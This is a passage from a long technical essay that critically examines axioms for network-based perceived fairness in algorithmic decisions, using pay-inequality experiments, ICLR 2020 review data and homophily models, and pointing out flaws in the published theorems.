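Card and colleagues changed what people knew about their peers' pay, but Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018), in *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, changed the pay itself, which is closer to the comparison of h with h′. They employed 378 manufacturing workers in India in small teams for a month. In some teams everybody received the same daily wage, while in others the wage depended on each worker's initial productivity. They could therefore compare workers who earned the same amount but whose teammates earned different amounts. Where workers could not easily observe each other's productivity, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. Where they could clearly see that their better-paid teammates produced more, unequal pay had no discernible effect on either.

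If effort reflects perceived fairness, this result supports Masrour and colleagues' function over one that averages all neighbours regardless of merit. But the function uses each neighbour's true y, whereas the response in the workshops depended on whether workers could see the difference in productivity. A rejected author who doesn't know that a friend's paper had better reviews could resent the friend's success, even though the function ignores it.

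The third experiment compares the effects of learning what peers earn and what managers earn. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2022), in *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, studied 2,060 employees of a large company, many of whom had badly misjudged their colleagues' pay. They gave a random subset accurate information about the salaries of their peers or managers and tracked their behaviour in company records. Employees who learned that their peers earned 10 per cent more than they had thought worked about 9.4 per cent fewer hours. Those who learned the same about their managers worked about 1.5 per cent more hours and became more optimistic about their own future pay.

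The reaction to managers' pay looks like the tunnel effect, in that employees may expect to earn similar pay after a promotion. This undermines the idea that good news about anyone in one's network moves the judgement in the same direction. It doesn't refute the neighbourhood expectation axiom, since an employee may work harder for a promotion while thinking that the boss earns too much. The axiom is most plausible when the decision is final, the people involved regard each other as equals, and the person judging got less than the others without seeing a reason for it. Masrour and colleagues' co-author network is much broader. It links a doctoral student's paper to papers by the student's supervisor, whose success may encourage the student.

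## Homogeneity, or the same judgement in the same situation

Locality, monotonicity and neighbourhood expectation each concern one person's judgements of two rules. They allow two applicants in exactly the same position to disagree, so that one calls a rejection fair and the other calls it unfair. Masrour and colleagues add a fourth axiom, homogeneity, to exclude this. (Economists use the same word for an unrelated condition about scaling.)

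Let G(v) be the part of the network that contains v, v's neighbours and the links among them. The axiom is:

if G(u) and G(v) are isomorphic with respect to h, then f(u, h) = f(v, h)

"Isomorphic" means that there is a one-to-one matching m between the members of G(u) and those of G(v) such that, for every member w,

h(w) = h(m(w)), y(w) = y(m(w)) and X(w) = X(m(w))

and linked pairs go to linked pairs. Here X(w) is the list of w's attributes, such as gender or institution. The usual definition also sends unlinked pairs to unlinked pairs. The printed one omits this, which makes no difference to the function that Masrour and colleagues propose, because it ignores links between neighbours.

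The prose explanation is looser than the formula. It requires the same perception whenever two people and their neighbourhoods "receive similar decision outcomes", and doesn't mention target outcomes, attributes or links. Suppose a university rejects a qualified applicant and an unqualified one, and each of them has two friends, one qualified and admitted, the other unqualified and rejected. All the decisions match, so the two applicants must agree under the prose version, but the formula allows them to disagree because their target outcomes differ. They disagree under the proposed function, which compares the qualified applicant with the friend who was admitted and the unqualified applicant with the friend who was rejected.

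### A flaw in the printed axiom

The formula has a flaw that Masrour and colleagues do not mention. The argument below is new, but short enough to check by hand.

The matching must pair everyone in the two neighbourhoods, but it need not pair u with v. Suppose u and v are both qualified and know only each other, and the rule accepts v and rejects u. Then G(u) and G(v) are the same network, containing two people and one link. Matching each person with themselves preserves everything, so the axiom requires u and v to make the same judgement. But under the proposed function, u expects 1 and gets 0, which u judges unfair, while v expects 0 and gets 1, which v judges fair. The function therefore violates an axiom that Masrour and colleagues claim to have proved it satisfies.

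Their proof assumes that isomorphic neighbourhoods give u and v the same expected outcome, but the expectations here are 1 and 0. The step from equal expectations to equal judgements also fails, because a judgement depends on the person's own decision as well.

A different function would not help much. G(u) and G(v) are the same network whatever the rule decides, so the printed axiom makes u and v agree about every rule. If we change the rule so that it accepts u as well, and leave v's decision alone, u's judgement cannot become less favourable, by monotonicity, and v's cannot become more favourable, by neighbourhood expectation. Since the two always agree, neither judgement can change. The same argument applies to changes in v's decision, so u and v must either both call every possible rule fair or both call every possible rule unfair. This extends to any group of friends who all know each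 other and nobody else.

Requiring the matching to send u to v, so that m(u) = v, repairs the axiom. Then u and v must have received the same decision, and the matching sends u's neighbours to v's neighbours with the same decisions and target outcomes. The proposed function gives both people the same expectation and the same judgement, so the proof holds. Masrour and colleagues almost certainly intended this. In the shorter conference version, they describe the axiom as applying when two people with similar neighbourhoods "receive the same decision outcomes", although the formula there has the same flaw.

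### What the repaired axiom leaves open

In the chain of six applicants, a3 and b2 are the only pair whose neighbourhoods match if we ignore the groups. The rule rejected both, and each knows one person who got in and one who did not. But a3 belongs to group A and b2 to group B, and X includes the protected attribute, so their neighbourhoods don't match. The repaired axiom therefore places no constraint on the chain.

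More generally, a function can satisfy the axiom even if it makes every woman find her rejection fair and every man find his unfair. That is odd for a condition that Masrour and colleagues introduce to ensure consistency. One could defend it by arguing that a history of discrimination gives members of some groups more reason to be suspicious of the same rejection. Alternatively, deleting the protected attribute from X would force a3 and b2 to agree. The proposed function already satisfies this stronger version, because it never uses group membership.

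The unprotected attributes cause a different problem. If they are detailed enough, no two neighbourhoods match, and every perception function satisfies the axiom trivially. Twenty yes-or-no attributes allow more than a million profiles, and a match requires the person and every neighbour to have the same profile as their counterpart. In the ICLR network, a paper has about 33 neighbours on average, so a match typically involves 34 pairs of papers.

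Shortening the list makes the axiom stronger but less plausible, since people who match on a short list may differ in something that reasonably affects their judgement. Requiring only similar attributes would avoid the need for exact matches, but someone would then have to say how similar is similar enough, the difficulty Dwork and colleagues face with their metric.

### Anonymity and treating like cases alike

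Charpentier describes homogeneity as "isomorphism invariance". In its ordinary sense, isomorphism invariance is closer to anonymity, the requirement that names make no difference. Under anonymity, if people trade places in the network, along with their decisions, qualifications and attributes, their judgements trade places too.

The repaired axiom is stronger than anonymity in one way. Suppose a function makes people object more readily to a rejection when many qualified people are two links away. The function satisfies anonymity because it uses no names. It also satisfies locality at radius 1, because it depends on those distant people's qualifications and not on their decisions. But it violates homogeneity, because it can give different judgements to two people whose immediate neighbourhoods match.

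In another way the repaired axiom is weaker, because it compares two people only under a single rule. Suppose u and v, who know only each other, are alike in every attribute, but u objects to being rejected when v gets in, while v doesn't object to being rejected when u gets in. Anonymity forbids this double standard, but homogeneity permits it because no single rule puts both of them in that position. If the matching could compare u under one rule with v under another, homogeneity would forbid it too. The axiom would then also imply locality, since one could match a person with themselves under two rules that agree on the whole neighbourhood.

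The principle behind similarity-based fairness, that like cases should be treated alike, constrains decisions. Homogeneity constrains only judgements, so no decision rule can violate it. If a university accepts one of two identical applicants and rejects the other, it has treated like cases differently, but the repaired axiom doesn't apply to the pair because the applicants received different decisions.

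### Do people in the same situation agree?

How well homogeneity describes real people depends on how much their judgements are shaped by the situation rather than by who is judging. Studies of algorithms in the United States suggest that a person's politics and experience affect their judgement, though less than the decision procedure does.

In 2021, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 329 people whether it was fair for a bail algorithm to use each of eight facts about a defendant, such as prior offences, age or race. Respondents' average fairness rating, on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.236 points for each step from very liberal to very conservative on a five-point scale of political views, so the two extremes differed by about one point. Respondents' own age, gender, race and education had no detectable effect on the average. Those who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile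 felonies 0.82 points lower than those who had not, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower.

All the political groups ranked the eight facts in almost the same order, but this does not show that the axiom holds, because a perception function returns only "fair" or "unfair". Two people who rank cases identically but use different thresholds for fairness will disagree about every case between those thresholds.

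Larger experiments found more agreement about some algorithms than about others. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 598 people about hiring and 595 about bail. Some participants read about an algorithm that treated all groups equally, others about one that favoured historically privileged groups, and others about an "affirmative" one that favoured historically marginalised groups. A control group read nothing about how the algorithm treated groups. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants asked about hiring rated equal treatment 2.1 points fairer than favouring the privileged and 1.2 points fairer than favouring the marginalised.

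The disagreements were mostly about the affirmative algorithm. In the bail experiment, non-white participants rated it fairer than white participants did, but the two groups did not differ over the other algorithms. In the hiring experiment, more liberal participants trusted and supported it more. Its fairness rating did not vary significantly with politics, although Lima and colleagues conclude that conservatives considered it as unfair as favouring the privileged. The gap between the fairness ratings of the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms grew by 0.42 points for each step towards the liberal end of the political scale, and much of this increase came from liberals judging the discriminatory algorithm more harshly.

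These differences are modest. With other factors set aside, the kind of algorithm explained about 19 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24 per cent for bail. Its interaction with politics in hiring, or with race in bail, explained about 2 per cent. Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to different beliefs about who is marginalised, since liberals named more groups. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust made no significant difference.

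Participants in both studies judged a procedure from the outside, but homogeneity concerns people judging their own outcomes. Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment with Mechanical Turk workers is closer to this. According to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' summary, failing lowered the fairness ratings given by women and less educated workers more than those given by others. This counts against a version of the axiom that leaves gender and education out of X, although those workers' neighbourhoods are unknown.

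Evidence of this kind cannot refute the axiom as stated, because one can always add another attribute. If X includes political views and past experience of bail hearings, a liberal and a conservative are not in the same situation, and their disagreement is consistent with homogeneity. The axiom would be testable only with a fixed list of attributes, which Masrour and colleagues do not give.

### Fairness as a subjective matter

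Some researchers think the person affected should decide what belongs on the list. Tajouri and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *Subjective fairness in algorithmic decision-support*, distinguish being equal from "feeling equal". A decision-maker can establish from recorded features whether people are equal, but only the people concerned can report whether they feel equal.

In one example, two college applicants have similar exam results. An objective metric puts them 0.05 apart, and their chances of admission are 0.85 and 0.90, so the admission rule meets the Lipschitz condition with L = 1. The first applicant went to a worse school and had less help, so she thinks the real distance is 0.04, and by that measure the gap in their chances is too large. The second applicant accepts the distance of 0.05 and sees nothing wrong. An ordinary metric cannot represent both views, because it assigns one distance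 to each pair.

Tajouri and Tsoukiàs therefore give each person x a personal measure of similarity, and a set of people whom x regards as similar:

S(x) = {z : simₓ(x, z) ≥ δ}

Person x considers the treatment fair if and only if the rule treats x and everyone in S(x) similarly, to a degree above a threshold ε. Similarity need not be mutual. Alice may regard Bob as her equal and object when he gets a raise and she does not. Bob may not see himself as similar to Alice, so he would not object if their outcomes were reversed.

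Two people with identical recorded neighbourhoods can therefore disagree, which violates homogeneity. But the definition has its own kind of homogeneity, because δ and ε are the same for everyone. Two people must make the same judgement if they receive the same decision and the people they each regard as similar also receive the same decisions. The dispute with Masrour and colleagues is therefore about who describes the situation, rather than whether the same situation requires the same judgement.

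The definition also conflicts with the neighbourhood expectation axiom, because it allows an accepted person such as a2 to object while friends of equal standing are rejected, and to stop objecting once those friends are accepted.

Tajouri and Tsoukiàs also claim that a process is fair if the whole population finds the explanations for it convincing, which is harder to accept. In their example, Alice learns that Bob got the raise because he had brought in a large client, and the process is fair if she accepts this. But she might accept a false explanation, or accept a true one only because she has stopped expecting anything better. Requiring unanimity also means that one person whom no argument can persuade can make a process unfair.

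*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) respects disagreement without giving everyone a veto by weighting each comparison by the share of stakeholders who endorse it. If half of them think that one person deserves treatment at least as good as another's, but the first person's chance of a good outcome is 30 percentage points lower, the gap counts as 15 points. The algorithm then keeps the average weighted gap below a chosen limit.

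Meeting several standards in full can require moving scores much further than meeting any one of them. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) gives an example in which four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard requires the first two scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and likewise the last two. Another requires the same of the middle two. A designer can satisfy either standard without moving any score by more than 1/12, but satisfying both means moving some scores by 1/4, because all three gaps must then shrink to 1/6. Shah proves that with n people, meeting all the standards may require up to n − 1 times the movement that the most demanding single standard requires.

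## How much the four axioms determine

Masrour and colleagues propose a perception function under which v finds a decision fair when E[h(v)] ≤ h(v). The expectation E[h(v)] is the share of v's comparable neighbours, those with the same target outcome, who are accepted.

Everyone in the chain of six applicants is qualified, so each compares themselves with all their neighbours. Applicant a1 expects 1, while a3 and b2 each expect 1/2. All three get 0 and find this unfair. Applicant b1, whose neighbours were all rejected, expects 0 and finds the rejection fair. Under this function, three of the four rejected applicants therefore have a complaint, although all four are equally good.

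### Theorem 1

The proof that this function satisfies the axioms, which Masrour and colleagues call Theorem 1, does not depend on the average. It works for any expectation with three properties:

1. If two rules treat v's neighbours identically, v's expectation is the same under both.
2. If v's neighbours do at least as well under a second rule, v's expectation is at least as high.
3. If two people's neighbourhoods match, their expectations are equal.

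If v's own decision improves while the neighbours' decisions stay the same, the expectation doesn't change. An expectation no higher than the old decision is therefore no higher than the new one, so monotonicity holds. If the neighbours do better instead, the expectation can only rise or stay the same, so a fair judgement may become unfair but not the reverse, and neighbourhood expectation holds. In the printed proof, the expectation decreases at this step, which is a slip, since the next sentence relies on its being larger. Two people in matching positions have equal expectations and, under the repaired homogeneity axiom, equal decisions, so they judge alike.

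In the longer version of the paper, Masrour and colleagues point out that any expectation with these properties would work in place of their average. This makes the theorem more general, but it also means the theorem is no reason to prefer the average. For example, somebody could always expect 0 and find everything fair, or always expect 1 and find every rejection unfair. Both expectations have all three properties.

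Rival functions are already in print. Charpentier states that his average over all neighbours encodes the same four axioms. In *Fairness in Social Network Analysis*, the first author's doctoral dissertation, Masrour Shalmani (2021) also averages over all neighbours but gives more weight to similar ones. He needed a version for ranking papers when nobody knows which ones deserve acceptance, and he proves that this version, an expectation, also has the three properties.

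These functions can give different judgements in simple cases. In the homogeneity example, an unqualified applicant is rejected, as is her unqualified friend, while her qualified friend gets in. She finds her rejection fair under the original function, but under Charpentier's she expects 1/2 and finds it unfair.

### Which axioms are needed

Masrour and colleagues do not examine whether their axioms are independent or how many functions satisfy them. The answers below are new, except where credited to others, but deriving them takes little more than counting.

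Locality is redundant because it follows from neighbourhood expectation, as shown earlier. The other three axioms are independent, because for each one there is a function that violates it but satisfies the other two and locality.

Suppose everybody judges their own decision fair if it is a rejection and unfair if it is an acceptance. This rule violates monotonicity, because accepting v changes v's judgement from "fair" to "unfair". It satisfies neighbourhood expectation because the neighbours' outcomes don't affect the judgement, and homogeneity because people in matching positions have the same decision.

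Suppose that people find the decision about them fair only if the rule accepted at least one of their neighbours. This violates neighbourhood expectation, because a person's judgement becomes more favourable when the rule accepts the first of their neighbours. Monotonicity still holds because the person's own outcome makes no difference, and homogeneity holds because matching neighbourhoods contain equally many accepted people.

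The other axioms don't imply homogeneity. Suppose that Alice objects to everything and nobody else objects to anything. Nobody's judgement ever changes, so the other axioms hold. But homogeneity fails if somebody else can be in Alice's position, for example if Alice and Bob know only each other, have the same qualifications and attributes, and both get in.

### Counting the permissible judgements

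The function under which everybody finds everything fair satisfies all four axioms. To count the alternatives, take a person v with n interchangeable neighbours, meaning that v cares how many of them the rule accepts but not which ones. Let k be the number accepted.

By neighbourhood expectation, raising k never turns "unfair" into "fair". There must therefore be one threshold for when the rule rejects v and another for when it accepts v:

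- after a rejection, v judges the decision fair exactly when k < a
- after an acceptance, v judges the decision fair exactly when k < b

Each threshold is a whole number from 0, which means that v always objects, to n + 1, which means that v never does. Monotonicity requires a ≤ b, because anything v would accept after a rejection v must also accept after an acceptance. Every such pair of thresholds is permissible, and the number of pairs is

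(n + 2)(n + 3) / 2

This gives a person with three neighbours 15 possible ways of judging, and a person with 33, the average in the ICLR network, 630. If the judgement may also depend on *which* neighbours get in, the number for three neighbours rises from 15 to 168. For eight neighbours, the number has 42 digits.

Homogeneity doesn't reduce these numbers for a single person, since it only restricts how different people's judgements relate. Its effect on a whole population depends on the list of attributes. In the chain, the two applicants at the ends have one neighbour each and 6 ways of judging, while the four in the middle have two neighbours each and 10 ways. If the attributes include the group, no two applicants are in matching positions, whatever the decisions are. Even if everyone judges only by counting acceptances, 6² × 10⁴ = 360,000 perception functions then satisfy all four axioms.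 If the attributes leave out the group, the two applicants at the ends must judge alike, and so must the four in the middle, which leaves 6 × 10 = 60 perception functions.

### The average hardly matters

When decisions are yes or no, the proposed function reduces to a simple test. Accepted people never object, as noted earlier. A rejected person v has h(v) = 0, and the average exceeds 0 whenever the rule accepts a comparable neighbour. So v finds the decision unfair exactly when the rule rejects v and accepts at least one comparable neighbour. This amounts to envy-freeness (nobody prefers another person's treatment to their own) among comparable neighbours.

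Once the average is positive, its size does not matter. If a rejected paper has 33 comparable neighbours, its author objects whether one or all 33 were accepted. The similarity weights in the dissertation would make no difference to yes-or-no decisions either. They shrink as papers become less alike but never reach zero, so one accepted neighbour, however dissimilar, is enough to make the average positive.

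The number of comparable neighbours, however, matters a lot. ICLR 2020 accepted 6.5 per cent of the papers below the rating threshold. Suppose a rejected paper from this set had neighbours drawn at random from the same set. The chance that at least one neighbour was accepted would be about 29 per cent with five neighbours and about 74 per cent with 20. The function therefore makes well-connected authors harder to satisfy even if their neighbours do no better than anyone else's. More neighbours raise the chance that the average is above zero, and the function depends only on that. They don't in themselves raise the average's expected value, although Masrour and colleagues suggest they do.

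The function is also undefined for anyone without comparable neighbours, because the formula then divides by zero. (Read literally, the formula requires at least one qualified and one unqualified neighbour, since it has a fraction for each kind. Nobody in the chain has an unqualified neighbour, so it is sensible to drop the fraction that doesn't apply.) For people with no neighbours, Charpentier sets the average to zero, which makes them content with any decision. The axioms permit this, but they also permit setting it to 1, so that these people object to every rejection, or to their own target outcome y, so that only the qualified ones object to rejection.

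### Conditions that single out the function

Three further conditions would lead from the axioms to the proposed function, at least for people who have a comparable neighbour:

1. Accepted people never object.
2. Nobody objects when the rule treats them and all their comparable neighbours alike.
3. A rejected person objects if the rule accepts even one comparable neighbour.

For a person with three neighbours, all comparable, the first condition fixes b at 4, which reduces the 15 ways of judging to the five in the table. The second excludes a = 0 and leaves four. The third requires a to be at most 1, so only one remains.

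| Threshold a | When a rejected person objects | An expectation that produces this | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Always | Always 1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | If at least one neighbour got in | The average, or the best neighbour's outcome | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | If at least two got in | The middle neighbour's outcome | Yes | No |
| 3 | If all three got in | The worst neighbour's outcome | Yes | No |
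| 4 | Never | Always 0 | Yes | No |

All five expectations have the properties that Theorem 1 requires. The other ten ways of judging also fit the form of the theorem, but only if a person can expect more than 1, which no decision can give. If an expectation must lie between 0 and 1, as an average or a probability does, the first condition holds automatically.

The first condition is redundant. By the second, an accepted person doesn't object when all her comparable neighbours are accepted. By neighbourhood expectation, she still doesn't object if the rule rejects some of them. So neighbourhood expectation and the last two conditions determine the function, and monotonicity and homogeneity follow.

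None of these three requirements is redundant. A person who finds everything unfair violates only the second condition, and one who finds everything fair violates only the third. Someone who finds a decision fair only if the rule treats her and her comparable neighbours alike satisfies both of these conditions but violates neighbourhood expectation. a2 would judge this way if a2 objected to the rejection of two equally qualified friends.

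This characterisation is shallow because the three numbered conditions together list the function's verdict in every case. They also assume a particular choice of whom to compare with. If "comparable" means any neighbour, the same conditions determine Charpentier's function instead, and the four axioms don't favour either reading.

### Is one accepted neighbour enough?

Under the second condition, if a rule rejects everybody, everybody finds it fair, since it favours no one. If a university turned away every applicant, for example, even the qualified ones would judge its rule fair. Masrour and colleagues accept this awkward consequence.

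The third condition is more disputable still, because it does not fit the reasoning behind the function. Neighbours' success is supposed to matter because it raises expectations, and an author who saw one comparable paper in 33 get in has little reason to have expected acceptance. A natural remedy is to add a tolerance t:

f(v, h) = 1 if E[h(v)] ≤ h(v) + t, and 0 otherwise

With t = 1/2, a rejected person objects only if more than half of the comparable neighbours got in. This version satisfies all four axioms and the first two conditions. For a person with three comparable neighbours, changing t produces each of the last four rows of the table, so the axioms and the first two conditions do not determine how much disappointment people tolerate.

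The third condition also guarantees an objection whenever equally qualified people form a connected network and a rule accepts some but not all of them, because at least one rejected person is then linked to an accepted one. In the chain, someone objects however two places are awarded. Accepting two neighbours at one end, such as a1 and a2, produces the fewest objections, since only a3 objects. A fair lottery would usually produce more, even though it treats everyone equally before the draw.

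The average matters again when decisions are scores instead of yes or no. Suppose a paper has a score of 0.6 and its two neighbours have 0.5 and 0.8. The plain average of the neighbours' scores is 0.65, so the paper's author objects. If the first neighbour is similar enough to get three times the weight of the second, the average falls to 0.575 and the author is content.

But scores don't remove the problem of unavoidable complaints. Masrour Shalmani proves that, with his weighted average, everybody is content if and only if all the papers in each connected part of the network have the same score. If the scores in a connected part differ, at least one of its lowest-scoring papers has a neighbour with a higher score. None of that paper's neighbours has a lower score, so their average exceeds its own and its author objects. Satisfying everybody therefore requires ignoring the differences between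 the reviews of connected papers. Partly for this reason, Masrour Shalmani does not recommend maximising perceived fairness on its own.

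## From individual perceptions to parity between groups

Masrour and colleagues also use their perception function to compare groups. They define a group's fairness visibility as the share of its members who judge their own decision fair. For a group c with members V(c),

FV(c) = Σ f(v, h) / |V(c)|, summing over every v in V(c)

A rule satisfies fairness visibility parity when two groups have the same visibility.

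In the chain of six applicants, the rule accepts a third of each group, so demographic parity holds. Whether visibility parity holds depends on how far the applicants can see.

| Radius | Who objects | Visibility of A | Visibility of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a1, a3, b2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | a1, a3, b1, b2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Only b1's judgement changes. At radius 1, b1 sees nobody get in and finds the rejection fair, but at radius 2, b1 sees a2 and b3 get in and objects.

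Accepted people never object under this function, so a group's visibility is its acceptance rate plus the share of its members who were rejected but see no comparable person accepted. For group B at radius 1, that is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

The added share can rise when a group does worse. Suppose the rule also rejects b3. Then b2 stops objecting because b2 no longer has an accepted friend, and b3 doesn't object because b3 knows only b2, who is also rejected. Group B's visibility at radius 1 rises from 2/3 to 1 while its acceptance rate falls from 1/3 to 0. High visibility is therefore poor evidence that a rule treats a group well.

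### What happens as people see more

Theorem 2 of Masrour and colleagues links visibility to demographic parity. It assumes a connected network and a rule that accepts at least one qualified and at least one unqualified person. As the radius grows, each group's visibility then tends to its acceptance rate. The proof has three steps:

1. In a connected network, some route joins any two people. Once the radius is as long as the longest of the shortest routes (the network's diameter), everyone sees the whole population.
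2. Every rejected person then sees somebody with the same target outcome get in, so their expectation is above zero and they object.
3. Accepted people still don't object.

At that point f(v, h) = h(v) for everybody, and visibility equals the acceptance rate exactly. The chain has a diameter of 5 but gets there at radius 2. Visibility can only fall or stay level on the way, because a larger radius adds people to compare with and removes nobody. (This counts people who see nobody comparable as content.)

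Masrour and colleagues add the corollary that, on a connected network, a rule satisfies demographic parity if and only if visibility parity holds at every sufficiently large radius. As printed, the corollary is false because it omits the assumption about whom the rule accepts. Suppose a university accepts exactly the qualified applicants, who make up half of group A and a quarter of group B. Every rejected applicant is unqualified and sees no unqualified applicant accepted, so nobody objects at any radius. Both groups have a visibility of 1, but their acceptance rates are 50 and 25 per cent.

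The theorem applies if the university now accepts a single unqualified applicant by mistake, even if this is its only error in thousands of decisions. At a large enough radius, every other unqualified applicant objects, and visibility drops from 100 per cent in both groups to about 50 per cent in A and 25 per cent in B.

In the limit where everyone sees everything, the perception function depends only on whether a person got in, not on the network or the person's qualifications. Visibility parity then has the same weakness as demographic parity, because it counts a difference in qualifications between groups as unfairness.

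Charpentier states the same limit for rules that give people chances of acceptance, but it doesn't hold if people judge their chances. Suppose two equally large groups have chances of 0.6 and 0.4. With a large enough radius, everyone compares their own chance with the overall average of 0.5, so everyone in the first group is content and nobody in the second is. Visibility is therefore 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, rather than the 0.6 and 0.4 given by the stated limit. The version published in *Network Science* in 2026 treats judgements of chances and judgements of results separately, and gives the correct limit for each.

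### The papers at ICLR 2020

Masrour and colleagues tested visibility on the 2,212 papers that ICLR 2020 reviewed, of which it accepted 687. They called authors famous if they were among the 500 machine-learning researchers with the highest h-index, a measure of citations, on Google Scholar. They also grouped papers by whether any author was from one of the ten top-ranked universities for computer science. In the table, derived from their counts, the true positive rate is the share of papers above the rating threshold that the conference accepted, and the false positive rate is the share of papers below the threshold that it accepted.

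| Papers | Number | Acceptance rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a famous author | 272 | 39.3% | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| Without one | 1,940 | 29.9% | 82.5% | 6.3% |
| With a top-university author | 573 | 39.1% | 90.0% | 9.4% |
| Without one | 1,639 | 28.2% | 80.6% | 5.6% |

Masrour and colleagues conclude that the decisions favoured famous authors and top universities. The evidence about fame is weak. According to a standard test, if fame made no difference, chance would still produce a gap in true positive rates at least this large about one time in nine, and a gap in false positive rates at least this large nearly half the time. The gaps for universities are much harder to attribute to chance.

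The perceptions at radius 1 show the opposite pattern. No author reported a perception, and the function computes them all from the decisions and the network. It classes the decisions as unfair for most papers by famous authors and as fair for most other papers. Most of the papers with an unfair result were rejected and had ratings below the threshold. Around 10 per cent of the rejected papers by famous authors had an expectation close to zero, compared with more than 40 per cent of the other rejected papers. If the function classed the decisions as fair for all of these low-expectation papers, visibility was about 45 per cent for famous authors and at least 58 per cent for everyone else.

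As the radius grew, visibility fell in both groups, but faster for authors who were not famous, until famous authors had the higher visibility. The same happened for universities, where Masrour and colleagues consider a radius of 2 enough to reveal the "true bias" of the decisions. The network is not connected, so visibility does not quite reach the acceptance rates of 39.3 and 29.9 per cent.

Those acceptance rates are a questionable standard for true bias because famous authors' papers also had better ratings. Of their papers, 39 per cent were rated above the threshold, against 31 per cent of the others. If the conference had accepted famous authors' papers at the same true and false positive rates as everyone else's, it would still have accepted 36 per cent of them. About two thirds of the gap in acceptance rates comes from the ratings, and one third from different decisions on papers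 in the same ratings category. Reviewers may have been biased too, but Masrour and colleagues assume ratings reflect merit.

Even the remaining third is hard to interpret, because the threshold puts papers with quite different ratings in the same category. Researchers who compared papers with similar scores have reached conflicting conclusions about whether an author's institution affects acceptance. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) reports that an affiliation with a top-ten institution raised a paper's chance of acceptance at ICLR after controlling for its average score. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) matched borderline ICLR papers from 2017 to 2022 on ratings, topic and the tone of their reviews, and found no evidence that area chairs, who make the final recommendations, favoured high-ranking institutions. Under an additional assumption, papers from those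 institutions did slightly worse.

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), a larger and more recent study, found a small gap. Among borderline ICLR papers with equal scores, the acceptance rate was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower for those without an author from a top-25 institution. The gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors were identifiable from a preprint posted before the decision, and 0.2 points for the rest. This is consistent with area chairs using an institution's reputation as a clue to quality, although reviewing is meant to be anonymous.

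Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for signs that the conference held some authors to a higher standard. If it demanded more of less prestigious authors, for example, their papers should have done better afterwards than other papers with the same scores and the same decision. Across 27 tests of prestige, country and gender, using outcomes such as citations and where rejected papers eventually appeared, no such pattern remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They don't treat this as proof of equal treatment, because these tests would not detect an area chair who uses reputation accurately. Their estimates for prestige begin in 2021, so they do not settle what happened in 2020.

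### Why well-connected groups look less content

The order at radius 1 has a simpler explanation than anyone's attitude to fame. Papers by famous authors have more links, and, as noted earlier, the function makes well-connected authors harder to satisfy. If each of k comparable neighbours gets in with probability q, independently of the others, a rejected author objects with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

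For papers below the threshold, where q was about 0.065, this is 24 per cent with 4 such neighbours and 66 per cent with 16.

These differences between individuals add up to large differences between groups. Suppose two groups of authors have only papers below the threshold, and the conference accepts 6.5 per cent of each group's papers. If each author in the first group has 4 comparable neighbours and each in the second has 16, visibility is about 78 per cent in the first group and 38 per cent in the second, although the conference treats both groups identically.

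The number of links could account for the whole contrast between famous and other authors. If q is 0.065, about 39 per cent of rejected authors with 14 comparable neighbours are content, compared with about 10 per cent of those with 34. These figures are close to the reported shares. The difference in acceptance rates between the groups matters much less. Raising q from 0.063 to 0.078, the two groups' false positive rates, increases the probability that a rejected author with 16 neighbours is not content only from 65 to 73 per cent.

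The formula assumes that neighbours' results are independent, which is unlikely. Papers by the same research group, for example, may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where all k neighbours share one result, the probability of objecting is q, however large k is.

The effect can reverse under the more tolerant function described earlier, which is equally permissible and in which rejected authors object only if more than half of their comparable neighbours were accepted. An author with one neighbour then objects with probability 6.5 per cent, and one with four neighbours with probability 0.1 per cent, so well-connected authors are more contented. The finding that famous authors feel unfairly treated therefore depends at least as much on the function as on the conference.

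### Does segregation make unfairness more visible?

Charpentier claims that homophily widens the gap in perceived fairness between groups even when demographic parity holds. He uses a random network in which links are more likely within a group than between groups. With p for the overall density of links, the probability of a link is p(1 + ρ) within a group and p(1 − ρ) between groups, so ρ measures homophily. For small ρ and radius 1, his theorem gives the expected gap in visibility as

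C · ρ · Γ + smaller terms, where Γ = (μ(A) − μ(B)) − (e(A) − e(B))

Here C is a positive constant, μ is a group's average chance of acceptance, and e is the average chance that its members see among their neighbours.

The theorem assumes demographic parity, which makes μ(A) and μ(B) equal. Neighbours drawn from any mixture of the two groups then have the same average chance, so e(A) and e(B) are equal too, and Γ is zero. Charpentier acknowledges in a remark that the leading term vanishes in this case. Any remaining gap must have another source, such as differences in how chances are spread within each group or in how many links people have.

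When parity fails, his own proof points in the opposite direction from the claim. It contains an expression for the gap that is proportional to

(μ(A) − μ(B)) · (1 − 4ρ · π(A) · π(B))

where π is a group's share of the population. As homophily ρ increases, this gap shrinks. The reason is that people in a segregated network compare themselves mostly with their own group, so they see less of the difference between the groups.

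Yes-or-no decisions show the same tendency. Suppose the groups are equally large, everyone is equally qualified and has five neighbours, and the rule accepts 40 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B at random. If neighbours' results are independent, the expected visibilities are as follows.

| Links within a group | Acceptance rate that A sees | Acceptance rate that B sees | Visibility of A | Visibility of B |
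| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As likely as between groups | 30% | 30% | 50% | 33% |
| Three times as likely | 35% | 25% | 47% | 39% |
| The only links | 40% | 20% | 45% | 46% |

With complete segregation, group B is slightly more content than group A, although its members are half as likely to be accepted. If the rule instead accepts 30 per cent of each group, both visibilities are 42 per cent in every row, so homophily makes no difference.

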